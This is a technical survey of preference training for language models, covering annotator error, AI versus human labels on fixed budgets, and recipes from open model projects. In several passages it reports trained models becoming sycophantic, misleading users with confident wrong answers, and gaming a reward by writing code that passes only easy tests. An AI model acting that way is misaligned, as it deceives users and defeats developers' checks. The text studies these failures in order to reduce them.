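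A defender of preference training could argue that these failures come from poor labels and weak oversight rather than the method itself. This is largely right for sycophancy, since training amplifies a bias in the comparisons. The persuasion experiments also support the argument, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, their models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

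Overoptimisation lowered quality in the experiments by Gao and colleagues even though the labels were perfect by definition, since the large reward model's scores were the standard of quality. Any reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons will make some errors, and training tends to favour answers that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly. Perfect labels on chat data also would not preserve a model's ability in French.

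The hardest cases for this reply are errors that careful annotators cannot detect. Suppose a policy answers a type of question correctly 70% of the time, and annotators cannot tell which answers are right. If they choose right and wrong answers equally often when comparing the two, training leaves accuracy at 70%. But wrong answers may look slightly better, because a model can invent evidence that fits them. If annotators prefer the wrong answer 55% of the time, accuracy falls to 66% with β = 1 and to 51% with β = 0.25.

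A developer would need nearly 400 pairs with known answers to distinguish that 55% from chance, so an ordinary quality check would probably miss the difference. This is a labelling fault, but knowing that does not help a developer who cannot get better labels. Preference training is the wrong way to teach a model to answer such questions correctly, however carefully the annotators work.

### Comparing the remedies

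Sometimes a few annotators can find the error, or a program can check the answer. The table shows how each of these remedies applies to the last example.

| | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 66% | 51% |
| One annotator in five always finds the right answer | 75% | 86% |
| A separate reward of 1 point for a correct answer | 84% | 98% |

When annotators could find an error but are in a hurry, the obvious remedy is to give them **time to check facts**. In this example, accuracy stops falling once one annotator in eleven finds the right answer, provided the developer trains on every individual label. Majority voting, or a filter that drops outlying labels, could remove most of the benefit. Extra time also helps against sycophancy if annotators use it to check the user's claim as well as the response.

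Expert annotators should help when finding an error takes specialist knowledge. But Wen and colleagues did not vary their evaluators' skill or time limits, so their study cannot show how much expertise helps. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o that had not shown up in the trial with users. Experts are probably most valuable on prompts where a confident error would be harmful, and as reviewers who can stop a launch.

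**Separate correctness rewards** are the strongest remedy for factual errors, as long as the check is thorough. Programs in the APPS dataset come with 34 tests on average, and when the model was rewarded for passing only the two easiest, it learned to write programs that looked correct. The reward must also be large enough to outweigh annotators' preference for wrong answers. In the example, that slight preference gives wrong answers a 0.2-point advantage, so a bonus of 0.1 would only slow the decline in accuracy. For sycophancy, developers can add prompts that state a known falsehood and reward responses that correct it.

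**A stronger KL penalty** limits the damage from every kind of reward error, but it also limits the improvement. Gao and colleagues found that varying the penalty had an effect like stopping training early. It did not give better true quality for the same divergence from the starting policy, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. A stronger penalty is therefore a sensible precaution when a developer has few labels or doubts their accuracy, but it is a poor substitute for correcting them. Developers can get similar protection by testing saved copies of the policy for accuracy during training and keeping the best one.

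Fresh comparisons are best suited to correcting overoptimisation because they correct the reward model on the responses the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise final quality by b × d × log k. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that every round behaves like the first. New labels from the same annotators would still repeat any error those annotators all miss.

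## Choosing between human and AI labels on a small budget

A developer with $400 can buy about 300 human comparisons at the crowdwork price of $1.30 each, or have language models write and label about 39,000. Earlier studies mostly compared the two sources at equal numbers of examples, which doesn't account for the price difference. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared them at equal budgets.

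### What the same money bought

The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on two tasks, holding helpful conversations and summarizing Reddit posts. For the AI data, they instructed Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT to write conversations and posts while imitating a random persona, and the same model then wrote two responses to each. Qwen-3-32B compared the two responses 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. The main human data were HelpSteer3's general comparisons and the summary comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' TL;DR dataset.

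| Budget | Human comparisons | AI-labelled, helpfulness | AI-labelled, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

An AI-labelled comparison cost 1.02 cents for helpfulness and 1.94 cents for summaries, and about 99% of that paid for the 32 votes on each pair. For an average helpfulness pair, 92% of the votes matched the majority, so most of them added little. With only two votes per pair, one for each order of the responses, a helpfulness comparison would cost less than a tenth of a cent, and a developer could pay for more votes when the first two disagree.

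After each model was trained, another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared its responses with the ones people had preferred in the test data. The AI-labelled data produced most of their gain within a few hundred dollars on helpfulness and within the first $100 on summaries. After that, win rates levelled off or fell. Olmo's helpfulness win rate dropped from 87.6% to 79.4% at the $1,000 budget, while the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Counting unfinished responses costs almost nothing, so a developer can do it at every checkpoint and run a full evaluation if the number jumps.

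Models trained on up to $1,000 of HelpSteer3 data performed about as well as they had before training. With $13,000 of data, Llama and Qwen overtook their best AI-trained versions, but Olmo did not. On summaries, human data never matched AI labels. Llama reached 59% with $13,000 of human comparisons and 72% with AI labels. Qwen, which could already summarise fairly well, fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It needed about 6,000, or $7,800, to recover and reached only 53% with 12,000. The researchers suspect that a small dataset disrupts a skill the model already has without providing enough data to improve it.

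Mixing the two sources did not help either. The researchers spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human comparisons and the rest on AI labels. With 1% of the budget, they could get about 12,700 AI-labelled pairs, more than the 9,900 human-labelled pairs they got with the other 99%. No mixture beat the better single source on average, and on summaries the Llama mixtures scored 52% to 56%, lower than either source alone. The researchers used each mixture in a single training run, so the result does not rule out a benefit from using AI labels first and human labels later, much as Sun and colleagues changed datasets between rounds.

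### Preferences inferred from Reddit votes

Human preference data can also be free. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. In each pair, the preferred comment is the one with a higher score than an earlier comment on the same post. All three models trained on SHP did worse than they had without training.

Banerjee and colleagues had already tried to clean the data. They kept only four question-and-answer forums, including one about baking, used at most one pair from each post, and required the preferred comment to have more than twice the other's score. They suggest that a comment's score depends on its visibility, its humour and the forum's customs as well as its helpfulness. If a cook asks the baking forum to convert 350 °F to Celsius, a joke about American ovens may outscore the correct answer, "About 180 °C."

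Poor labels may not be the only cause. Before DPO, each model learned to imitate the winning comments, which taught it to write like a forum user instead of an assistant. Using the votes only to train a reward model would avoid that problem, but the experiment did not test this.

### How far the result applies

The experiment shows that AI-labelled data are a good first purchase for turning a small base model into an everyday assistant. It is weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because the human-labelled and AI-labelled data also had different prompts and responses.

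Much of the early gain probably came from imitation. The models being trained were base models, and two of them could hardly summarise. The model that wrote the AI data had already been trained to follow instructions, using examples that other people had collected and paid for. The price of one or two cents excludes that cost. A developer who starts with a model that already follows instructions would probably see a smaller gain. A direct test would compare labels from people and a language model on the same pairs.

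The test may also have favoured the AI data. The helpfulness prompts came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and the researchers had modelled the AI-written conversations on one from that dataset and matched their lengths to it. HelpSteer3's conversations are nearly six times as long. For summaries, Qwen-3-32B labelled the training data for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and gpt-oss-20b judged the results by similar criteria, with added strict rules on format and concision. The people who labelled TL;DR years earlier had followed different instructions. But a matching format is not enough, since human data from HH-RLHF did worse than HelpSteer3 on HH-RLHF's own prompts.

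The training settings disadvantaged small datasets. Every model trained on its data twice in batches of 16, so 76 human comparisons produced only about ten updates in each stage of training, while the AI data available for the same price produced more than 1,200. A developer with only 76 pairs would choose different settings, but no settings are likely to close a gap that large.

The outcome also depends on an LLM judge that two of the researchers checked on only 50 comparisons per task, too few to show whether it favours models trained on AI labels. A second judge, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the first on 84% of helpfulness comparisons but only 66% of summaries, so the summary results are less certain. Nobody measured factual accuracy separately, so a model that learned to make more confident mistakes could still have won.

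For helpfulness, the researchers tested no budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data might have overtaken AI data anywhere in that range. The estimate in the paper's abstract that human data needs a budget about a hundred times larger is therefore an upper limit.

Many human labels cost more than $1.30. The conclusions held at prices from $1.00 to $1.60. At the $25 per pair calculated earlier for three specialists, $13,000 buys 520 comparisons, and in this experiment a few hundred human comparisons had almost no effect. For everyday conversation, a higher price therefore strengthens the case for AI labels. But developers hire specialists for questions that a language model may get wrong, and the experiment did not focus on those.

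### Using human labels to guide AI labels

A developer who can afford only a few human labels may benefit more from using them to improve the AI labels than from training the model on them directly. Liu and colleagues used human labels this way for Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models. They collected 40 million pairs, almost all written by language models, from more than 40 public sources and set out to find which labels to trust.

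In the first stage, people verified a sample of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the verified ones. For each mistake the model made, a program fetched eight similar unverified pairs. For each correct prediction, the program fetched four pairs if the model's confidence was 60%, and one if it was 90%. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples in their prompts. After eight rounds, this stage had covered about a million pairs.

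The second stage used no human labour. The researchers trained another reward model on only the human-verified pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset only if its existing label agreed with this reward model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language models. The process kept 26 million pairs.

In a test of one round, filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-verified examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than AI labels alone did. This was still a smaller gain than human labels gave, but the same examples can guide any number of further AI labels.

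How people worked mattered as much as whether they were involved:

| What annotators had | Gain in reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | +0.4 |
| Also an AI-written description of the task and what to look for | +1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models for checking facts | +3.2 |

The three groups of pairs could differ by up to 0.6 points in how useful they were for training, so the first gain may be chance, but the last is much too large for that. HelpSteer3's ban on language-model tools may therefore have a drawback. Liu and colleagues allowed such tools but held annotators responsible for the final choice.

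The better data also improved policies. Reinforcement learning with the best new reward model tested raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on four chat benchmarks from 33.2 to 40.9, while an older Skywork reward model more than three times the size raised it only to 34.4.

The amount of human work behind these results is unclear. The paper reports fewer than 500,000 human-verified pairs and describes human effort as a couple of percent of the final data, which fits a number close to that limit. But at the weekly pace given earlier, 2,000 to 3,000 labels, people would have labeled only 78,000 to 117,000 pairs over the project's nine months. Either people verified far fewer than 500,000 pairs, or the weekly figure leaves out some of the work, such as batches that language models had checked in advance. For planning, about 100,000 is the safer figure, and at $0.10 to $0.70 each, those labels would cost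 $10,000 to $70,000.

One version of the paper's sample $50,000 budget goes over the limit. It spends $25,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each and $25,000 on 500,000 guided AI labels at $0.05 each, which uses the whole budget, then adds several million automatically checked pairs at $0.01 each. Three million of those pairs would add another $30,000. A small team can still use the method on a smaller scale by carefully verifying a few hundred pairs and putting the most relevant ones in the labelling model's prompt.

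### Sending likely mistakes to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used human labels to correct an AI-labelled dataset where it was most likely to be wrong. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on the result. They then calculated a gap for each pair:

gap = r(response the AI preferred) − r(response the AI rejected)

A large positive gap means the label fits what the reward model has learned from the other labels. Suppose GPT-4o usually chooses correct conversions but in one pair chose 200 °C over 180 °C. The reward model may score 180 °C higher, which makes the gap negative and shows that the label is inconsistent with the others. The method automatically reverses the labels with the most negative gaps and sends the next most suspicious pairs to people.

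In the next round, the reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, and on AI labels with large positive gaps. This selection leaves out many of the doubtful AI labels. After several rounds, the final reward model labels the whole dataset.

The researchers ran the method on HH-RLHF and TL;DR, then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each set of labels. The table gives its win rates against the same model with supervised fine-tuning alone, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

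| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus human labels on suspicious pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The targeted method needed human labels for 6% of HH-RLHF and 7% of TL;DR, or about 9,700 and 6,500 pairs. At $1.30 each, these labels would cost about $12,600 and $8,500, compared with $209,000 and $121,000 to label everything. Even the reduced cost is close to Banerjee and colleagues' highest budget. The true cost would probably be higher, because the method selects difficult pairs, which take longer to judge.

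Adding human labels without the method's other steps barely improved the reward model's accuracy. In a separate test on HH-RLHF that started with GPT-4o mini's labels, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. With the same number of human labels, but without repeating them or leaving out doubtful AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%.

These results have a serious weakness. Xu and colleagues simulated annotators by hiding the existing human labels and revealing each one only when the method called for it. They had also "corrected" the labels beforehand by training a reward model on all of them and reversing any that conflicted with its predictions, which changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The simulated annotators' answers therefore depended on the full set of human labels, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. They were also probably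 easier for another reward model to learn than real people's answers would be.

The correction seems to have improved the data, since DPO on the corrected HH-RLHF labels had a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 51.0% for DPO on the original labels. But a developer who hires annotators will get uncorrected labels, and so should expect a smaller gain.

Like RW-DPO, the method relies on mistakes being inconsistent. If GPT-4o preferred 200 °C every time, the gaps would be large and positive, and no person would see those pairs unless the developer also checked a random sample of confident labels.

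### Choosing the most informative pairs

A developer can also save money by skipping comparisons whose results are predictable. If p is the predicted chance that response A beats response B, p × (1 − p) measures how uncertain the result is. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so comparing two close responses usually reveals more than comparing a good response with a terrible one.

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tested this rule in a simulated tournament of 100 items with known scores. After each round, the program paired the items whose match outcomes seemed most uncertain. It recovered the true scores with fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, about 86% fewer than the more than 17,500 that random pairing needed to do better.

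Preference training is unlikely to save as much. A hundred items form only 4,950 pairs, so 17,500 comparisons are enough to repeat each pair three or four times. Developers usually have only two or a few responses to each prompt, and annotators cannot sensibly compare responses to different prompts, such as a cake recipe and an answer about tax. The experiment also did not train a language model. Choosing pairs in rounds makes annotators wait while the program updates its estimates.

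The better response in an uncertain pair may depend on a fact or on taste. One careful label can settle a question of fact, but on a question of taste it records only one reader's view. Liu and colleagues therefore prioritized pairs with a fairly objective answer and dropped those that annotators could not decide. A small team can do the same by having a language model sort uncertain pairs into those about fact and those about taste before paying anyone to label them.

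Sometimes it is better to buy a correct answer than a comparison. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, studied how to split a budget between correct answers and cheaper judgements of which of two AI answers is closer to the truth. In their theory, the estimate does not converge on the truth without some correct answers, however many comparisons a researcher buys. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price. The theory applies to estimating a statistic, such as how hedging relates to politeness, and not to training a model. But a similar problem arises in preference training when both responses are wrong, as in the cook's choice between 200 °C and 250 °C.

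### Letting users do the labelling

Developers who collect comparisons from their product's users can filter out careless users with the method from *Users as Annotators*. It relies on comparisons between responses from two models of different quality. Suppose attentive people prefer the stronger model's response 74% of the time. Over 50 comparisons, an attentive user would choose it about 37 times, and someone who clicks at random would choose it about 25 times. The method discards the labels of users whose counts suggest they were least attentive.

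In the paper's experiments, 400 users labelled 50 pairs each. Keeping only the most attentive 80% of users raised the win rate after DPO by 1 to 6 points, even though it left less data. The benefit depended on the gap between the two models that wrote the responses. When the same model wrote both, attentive users were indistinguishable from careless ones and filtering gained nothing.

However, the users were simulated, with a reward model making the attentive choices and a random process making the careless ones. *Users as Annotators* also assumes in its main tests that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often. A real user who likes the weaker model's shorter answers, or asks questions that the weaker model handles well, would look careless, so the filter could remove people whose tastes differ from the majority's. The filter also cannot detect attentive users who favor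 answers that agree with their own mistakes, as many Chatbot Arena voters seem to have done.

Collecting labels this way also means that some users have to read answers from a worse model. A developer with a few dozen users will struggle to collect 50 comparisons from each, so this approach suits an established product better than a new one.

### What AI labels inherit

AI labels reflect the biases of the model that produced them. Liu and colleagues noticed that language models had strong labelling biases that differed from model to model, especially on questions with several right answers or none. Repeated votes cannot remove a bias toward long answers that affects every vote, just as they cannot remove errors that annotators share.

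Combining votes from models by different developers helps if the models' biases differ. Liu and colleagues combined votes this way. Xu and colleagues chose a Claude model to judge policies trained on GPT-4o's labels because models tend to favour text from their own family. If the same model supplies both the labels and the final evaluation, a developer may measure only how well the policy has learned that model's preferences.

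The labelling model also sets a ceiling. Xu and colleagues' method made no lasting progress without human labels, since a reward model trained on GPT-4o mini's labels had nothing else to learn from. Liu and colleagues measured how often different methods reproduced their human-verified labels:

| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
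| People without language-model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models guided by people and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

The verified labels came from people who could use language models, so the table favours methods that combine people and models. Even so, AI labels differed most from human labels on subjective pairs. On mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues found language models more reliable than annotators without specialist training.

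The ceiling for AI labels is probably higher now, especially on questions of fact. GPT-4o and Qwen-3-32B are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Liu and colleagues could not afford to run the strongest reasoning models then available on the full dataset. Banerjee and colleagues leave open whether a stronger generator and labeller would change their results. A stronger model will also be better at predicting what people tend to like, but someone still has to tell it what a particular product's users want.

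Legal restrictions carry over too. Banerjee and colleagues used Persona Hub, a collection of invented personas whose licence forbids commercial use, and they plan to release their AI-labelled data under the same licence. A company could not train a commercial product on that data, even though Qwen-3-32B, which labelled it, has a permissive licence. The Reddit preferences have no formal licence, and the users who wrote the comments still own them. HelpSteer3 allows commercial use with attribution. Developers need to check the terms for the prompts, the model that writes the responses and the model that labels them, because any of these can restrict how the data can be used.

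### Spending $5,000

Suppose a small company wants to improve a cooking assistant and can hire a professional baker at $50 an hour. If the baker takes ten minutes over each pair, a label costs $8.33. The company could divide its money like this:

| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| AI labels for about 40,000 pairs | $400 |
| Baker's labels for 300 random pairs | $2,500 |
| Baker's labels for about 200 doubtful pairs | $1,700 |
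| New AI labels for all the pairs | $400 |

The 300 random pairs show how often the AI labels are right. If the baker agrees with 75% of those labels, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The doubtful pairs are those on which two labelling models disagree. Adding 200 human labels to 40,000 AI ones would hardly affect training, so the company should use the human labels as examples in the labelling model's prompt and then label everything again.

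The company should leave the baker's random pairs out of that prompt so that it can use them to check whether the second set of AI labels is better than the first. If the labelling model still makes mistakes about cake tin sizes, a short program that does the calculation will be cheaper and more reliable than more human or AI labels.

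## How open model projects obtain preference training

The cooking company in the last section would be adapting a model someone else had trained. Projects that build and publish their own models need preference data for every kind of request, from poems to database queries. According to Lambert, many teams new to RLHF leave out human data and use AI labels or a ready-made reward model.

### What counts as open

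Developers of open models have very different budgets. NVIDIA, Amazon and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, can afford annotators even when they choose not to hire any. Universities, nonprofits and volunteers usually cannot. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small language model trained for less than $5,090, so a $500,000 vendor contract would have cost about a hundred times as much as the model. Larger public projects may have plenty of computing time but still lack money for labels, since they cannot use computing time to pay annotators. For example, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS trained the Swiss Apertus models on a public supercomputer.

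"Open" also has several meanings. A model has *open weights* if anyone can download its parameters, and *open data* if anyone can inspect and reuse the examples that trained it. With *open collection methods*, the developer also publishes the annotators' guidelines, describes the annotators and explains which labels it discarded. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether a preference for long answers came from the annotators' taste or from their instructions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) adds *open values*, meaning published principles for how the model should behave.

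Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. HelpSteer3 comes close, since NVIDIA published both the comparisons and the guidelines. But NVIDIA also trained its recent models on newer human comparisons, which it describes only briefly. AI-labelled data are easier to make open, because a developer can publish the prompts, model names and code, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the process.

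### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: pairs written by other models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, released Tülu 3 in 2024 with a detailed recipe that other projects copied. In the recipe, several models answered each prompt, GPT-4o scored the answers, and the scores determined which answer was preferred. Ai2 then used the recipe for OLMo 2, focusing on permissively licensed data, as *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes.

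For the next generation, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, tried to improve the recipe with newer models and GPT-4.1 as the judge. The table shows how different preference data affected a 7-billion-parameter development model. The average covers nine benchmarks, and only AlpacaEval 2 tests open-ended chat.

| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised model) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
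| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 32B's answer preferred to Qwen3 0.6B's | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 | 49.8 |

Using better models to write the answers, and a better judge, did not raise the average test score at first. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the newer models all wrote good answers, which left too little difference between the chosen and rejected ones. They fixed this by making the rejected answers worse. Before the fix, the data had already raised the chat score by 12 points over OLMo 2's pairs, while scores on most of the other tests fell, so a developer who cared mainly about conversation might have been satisfied with it.

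The pairs from Qwen's two models needed no judge because the developers assumed that the model with 32 billion parameters would answer better than the one with 0.6 billion. This approach, called *delta learning*, relies on the difference between two answers more than on the quality of either. Training the team's reasoning model to imitate more of Qwen3 32B's answers made it worse, but training it to prefer those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's improved it.

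Combining both kinds of pairs gave the best average score, but one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, accounted for about 70% of the final gain. The final dataset for Olmo 3's chat model contained 125,000 pairs of each kind and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The larger Qwen model tended to write longer answers, so the developers dropped chat pairs whose answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. This lowered some mathematics scores, but Ai2's testers almost always preferred the more concise model, and it did better after reinforcement learning.

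Scores on AlpacaEval and a logic test stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs. Using a wider range of models to write the answers may be more useful than adding pairs. In one set of experiments with a small model, *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports small average gains of 0.55% when one strong and one weak model wrote all the answers, and 1.45% when many such combinations did.

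### Apertus 1.5: borrowed prompts and new answers

For Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, the Swiss team took Olmo 3's preference prompts but discarded the answers and labels. It used 24 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, to write new answers. Qwen3-235B scored each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team paired the answer with the highest average score, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring answer, as the rejected one, which produced about 246,000 pairs.

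The team then used online DPO. The 8-billion-parameter policy generated 12 answers to each prompt, a smaller Qwen model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. Online DPO alone worked well for the 8-billion-parameter model but made the 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle. Training the larger model on the fixed pairs before online DPO solved the problem.

Preference training raised the average on the team's development tests from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. Chat scores rose by 8.7 and 25.9 points, respectively.

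During online training the judge scored only helpfulness, because the four scores had turned out to be highly correlated. This saves time. The correlation may mean that good answers tend to be good in every way, but it may also mean that the judge lets its overall impression affect every score, as crowdworkers did when they gave misplaced answers low marks for accuracy. In that case, a separate score for truthfulness would add little protection against confident mistakes.

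### Rufus-Air: a ready-made reward model

Amazon could pay for human comparisons, but it used none of its own to train Rufus-Air. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained the public base model GLM-4.5-Air on reasoning, code and tool use, and finished with reinforcement learning against one of the Skywork reward models. They chose an existing reward model partly so that others could reproduce their work.

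The team also tried prompts from HelpSteer3, but these were varied and complicated, and the 8-billion-parameter reward model struggled to score them. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The team had more success with about 76,000 simpler prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, after removing examples with empty or broken responses. A dataset that is good for training a reward model may therefore be a poor source of prompts when that model is used to train another.

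On Arena-Hard v2, with a language model as judge, this stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks the team monitored changed by at most 1.3 points. Rufus-Air still scored lower on creative writing than the official GLM-4.5-Air, which has the same base model and scored 60.3%. Many other differences in training could explain that gap, but a borrowed reward model may not reflect a developer's own preferences.

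### Nemotron 3 Super: human comparisons and written principles

NVIDIA used human labels much more heavily for Nemotron 3 Super, released in March 2026. For the RLHF stage that followed training on verifiable rewards, NVIDIA trained a generative reward model on newly collected human preferences, HelpSteer3, and the parts of a public Chatbot Arena dataset that allow commercial use. It built the reward model from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B.

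The reward model can follow written principles, which NVIDIA used to guide the policy on safety and on questions about the policy's own identity. *Nemotron 3 Super* explains that the reward model had also supplied rewards during the earlier stage, alongside the automatic checks. That stage had no KL penalty, but NVIDIA added one for RLHF, with β set to 0.0001, to protect the skills the policy had already learned.

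NVIDIA has continued to collect human preferences, adding new ones for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which suggests that it still finds human comparisons useful. The reward model compared every response with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4. In its account of the RLHF stage, NVIDIA does not compare this reward model with one trained only on AI labels, so it is unclear how much the human data contributed.

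### What the computing costs

NVIDIA's *RLHF (Stage 3)* lists the full configuration for Nemotron 3 Super as 72 machines with a total of 576 GPUs. Of these machines, 32 were used only to generate responses. The table compares this with the other projects at $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues assume for an NVIDIA H100. Some projects used newer chips that may cost more. The Apertus figures assume four GPUs per machine, as in a later stage of its training.

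| Preference stage | GPUs | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think 32B: DPO, each run | 64 | $3,100 |
| Rufus-Air: reinforcement learning | 72 | $3,500 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B: online DPO | 96 | $4,600 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B: online DPO | 576 | $27,600 |
| Nemotron 3 Super: RLHF | 576 | $27,600 |

The online runs for Apertus each took less than 12 hours, so at this price they cost at most $2,300 and $13,800. Failed runs and tests of different settings add to these costs. NVIDIA also supplies a smaller configuration for testing, but it still needs 192 GPUs, which cost about $9,200 a day.

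A team that uses AI labels can easily spend more on computing than on the labels. About 40,000 AI labels cost $400, which is less than a fifth of the maximum computing cost of the smaller Apertus run.

### What developers take on when they borrow

**Licences.** Rufus-Air's supervised fine-tuning used 17 public datasets, one of which prohibits commercial use even though the model that generated it has a permissive licence. A company that copied the recipe would have to remove that dataset or get permission. Wang and colleagues trained their HelpSteer3 policies from a Llama model, so Meta's licence applies to those policies, however permissive the licence on the comparisons is. Ai2 removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences from its fine-tuning data, which supplied most of its preference prompts.

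Answers seem to go out of date faster than prompts. The Apertus and Rufus-Air teams both kept other people's prompts and had their own policies write new answers. But off-policy pairs can still be a good start. Olmo 3 improved after training on answers written entirely by other models, and the larger Apertus model needed to train on fixed pairs before it could learn from its own answers. Olmo 3's labelling also relied on GPT-4.1 as a judge, so nobody could repeat it exactly if OpenAI withdrew that model. Apertus used judges that anyone can download and keep.

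**Language coverage.** Only 2.5% of the prompts in Olmo 3's chat preference data come from Aya, the one source that Ai2 classes as multilingual, though other sources may contain a few more multilingual prompts. Apertus reused a filtered version of this set, although its first generation was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. Nemotron 3 Super was trained on text in 20 languages before fine-tuning, but NVIDIA (2026) lists only seven as supported. A model may therefore handle a language well but have had little training on what its speakers find helpful. Developers can add their own data to a public recipe. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a project that added about 5,400 preference pairs to a published Arabic–English recipe.

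A developer who uses other people's preference labels also adopts their definition of a helpful answer. The Skywork reward model learned from more than 40 sources, so Amazon has no single set of guidelines to consult when the model rewards the wrong thing. Pairs based on model size have no guidelines at all, and the policy may learn any habit that distinguishes the larger model from the smaller one.

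Sycophancy appears to be one such habit. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Later training on verifiable rewards did not remove the problem. In separate tests, training only on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophancy than training only on those based on size. Pairs based on size need no judge, but they may require more testing and correction by the developer.

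Written principles give developers back some control. The Apertus team published a charter and used it in the final training stage of the smaller model. A judge read each response alongside the charter and suggested improvements, and the policy learned to answer as if it had seen them. This took two hours on 128 GPUs, or about $500 at the price above. NVIDIA's reward model offers similar control. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that developers looked for weaknesses after each round of RLHF and could then change the principles without retraining the reward model. Both methods depend on a judge that interprets the principles correctly, which is one reason to keep some human labels for testing.

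### What to do with $1,000, $25,000 or $500,000

HelpSteer3 is free to download, so a small team does not have to pay the $1.30 per comparison that Banerjee and colleagues assumed in their equal-budget experiment. The team can train on 10,000 comparisons and pay only for computing. At that amount, human labels overtook AI labels for two of the three models.

A developer with $1,000 can try both AI and crowdworker preferences on a model of about 8 billion parameters. About 39,000 AI labels cost $400, and 300 crowdworker comparisons for testing cost $390. The remaining $210 pays for about 100 GPU-hours, which should be enough for two short DPO runs. A blind test with 300 comparisons of the model before and after training has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so it can detect only a clear improvement.

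With **$25,000**, a team can train on its own model's answers. One specialist at $50 an hour can label 1,000 pairs for about $8,300, and the AI labeller can use the most relevant ones as examples. Three specialists can judge 400 test pairs for $10,000. Two online DPO runs like the one for the smaller Apertus model would cost up to $4,600 in total, leaving about $2,000 for mistakes. Separate experiments support guiding AI labels with human ones and using online DPO, but the choice to combine them is a judgement.

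With **$500,000**, a developer can buy new human comparisons of its own model's answers. At the $60 per pair calculated earlier for specialists, 4,000 training pairs and 1,000 test pairs cost $300,000. Staff cost another $100,000. The remaining $100,000 pays for about three and a half days on 576 GPUs or four weeks on 72, and the smaller setup suits most teams better.

Four thousand pairs are not many, but the team can add them to HelpSteer3's 40,000. NVIDIA trained a leading reward model on only 10,000 human-labelled items, although it started from a very large base model (*Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, 2024). A small pilot should come first, as with any vendor contract.

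In the table, E marks an entry that is based on a published experiment. J marks a judgement, which may follow common practice that nobody has tested in a controlled way.

| | $1,000 | $25,000 | $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | AI labels and HelpSteer3, tried separately (E) | The model's own answers, with AI labels guided by 1,000 specialist labels (E for each part, J for the combination) | 4,000 new specialist comparisons, added to HelpSteer3 (J) |
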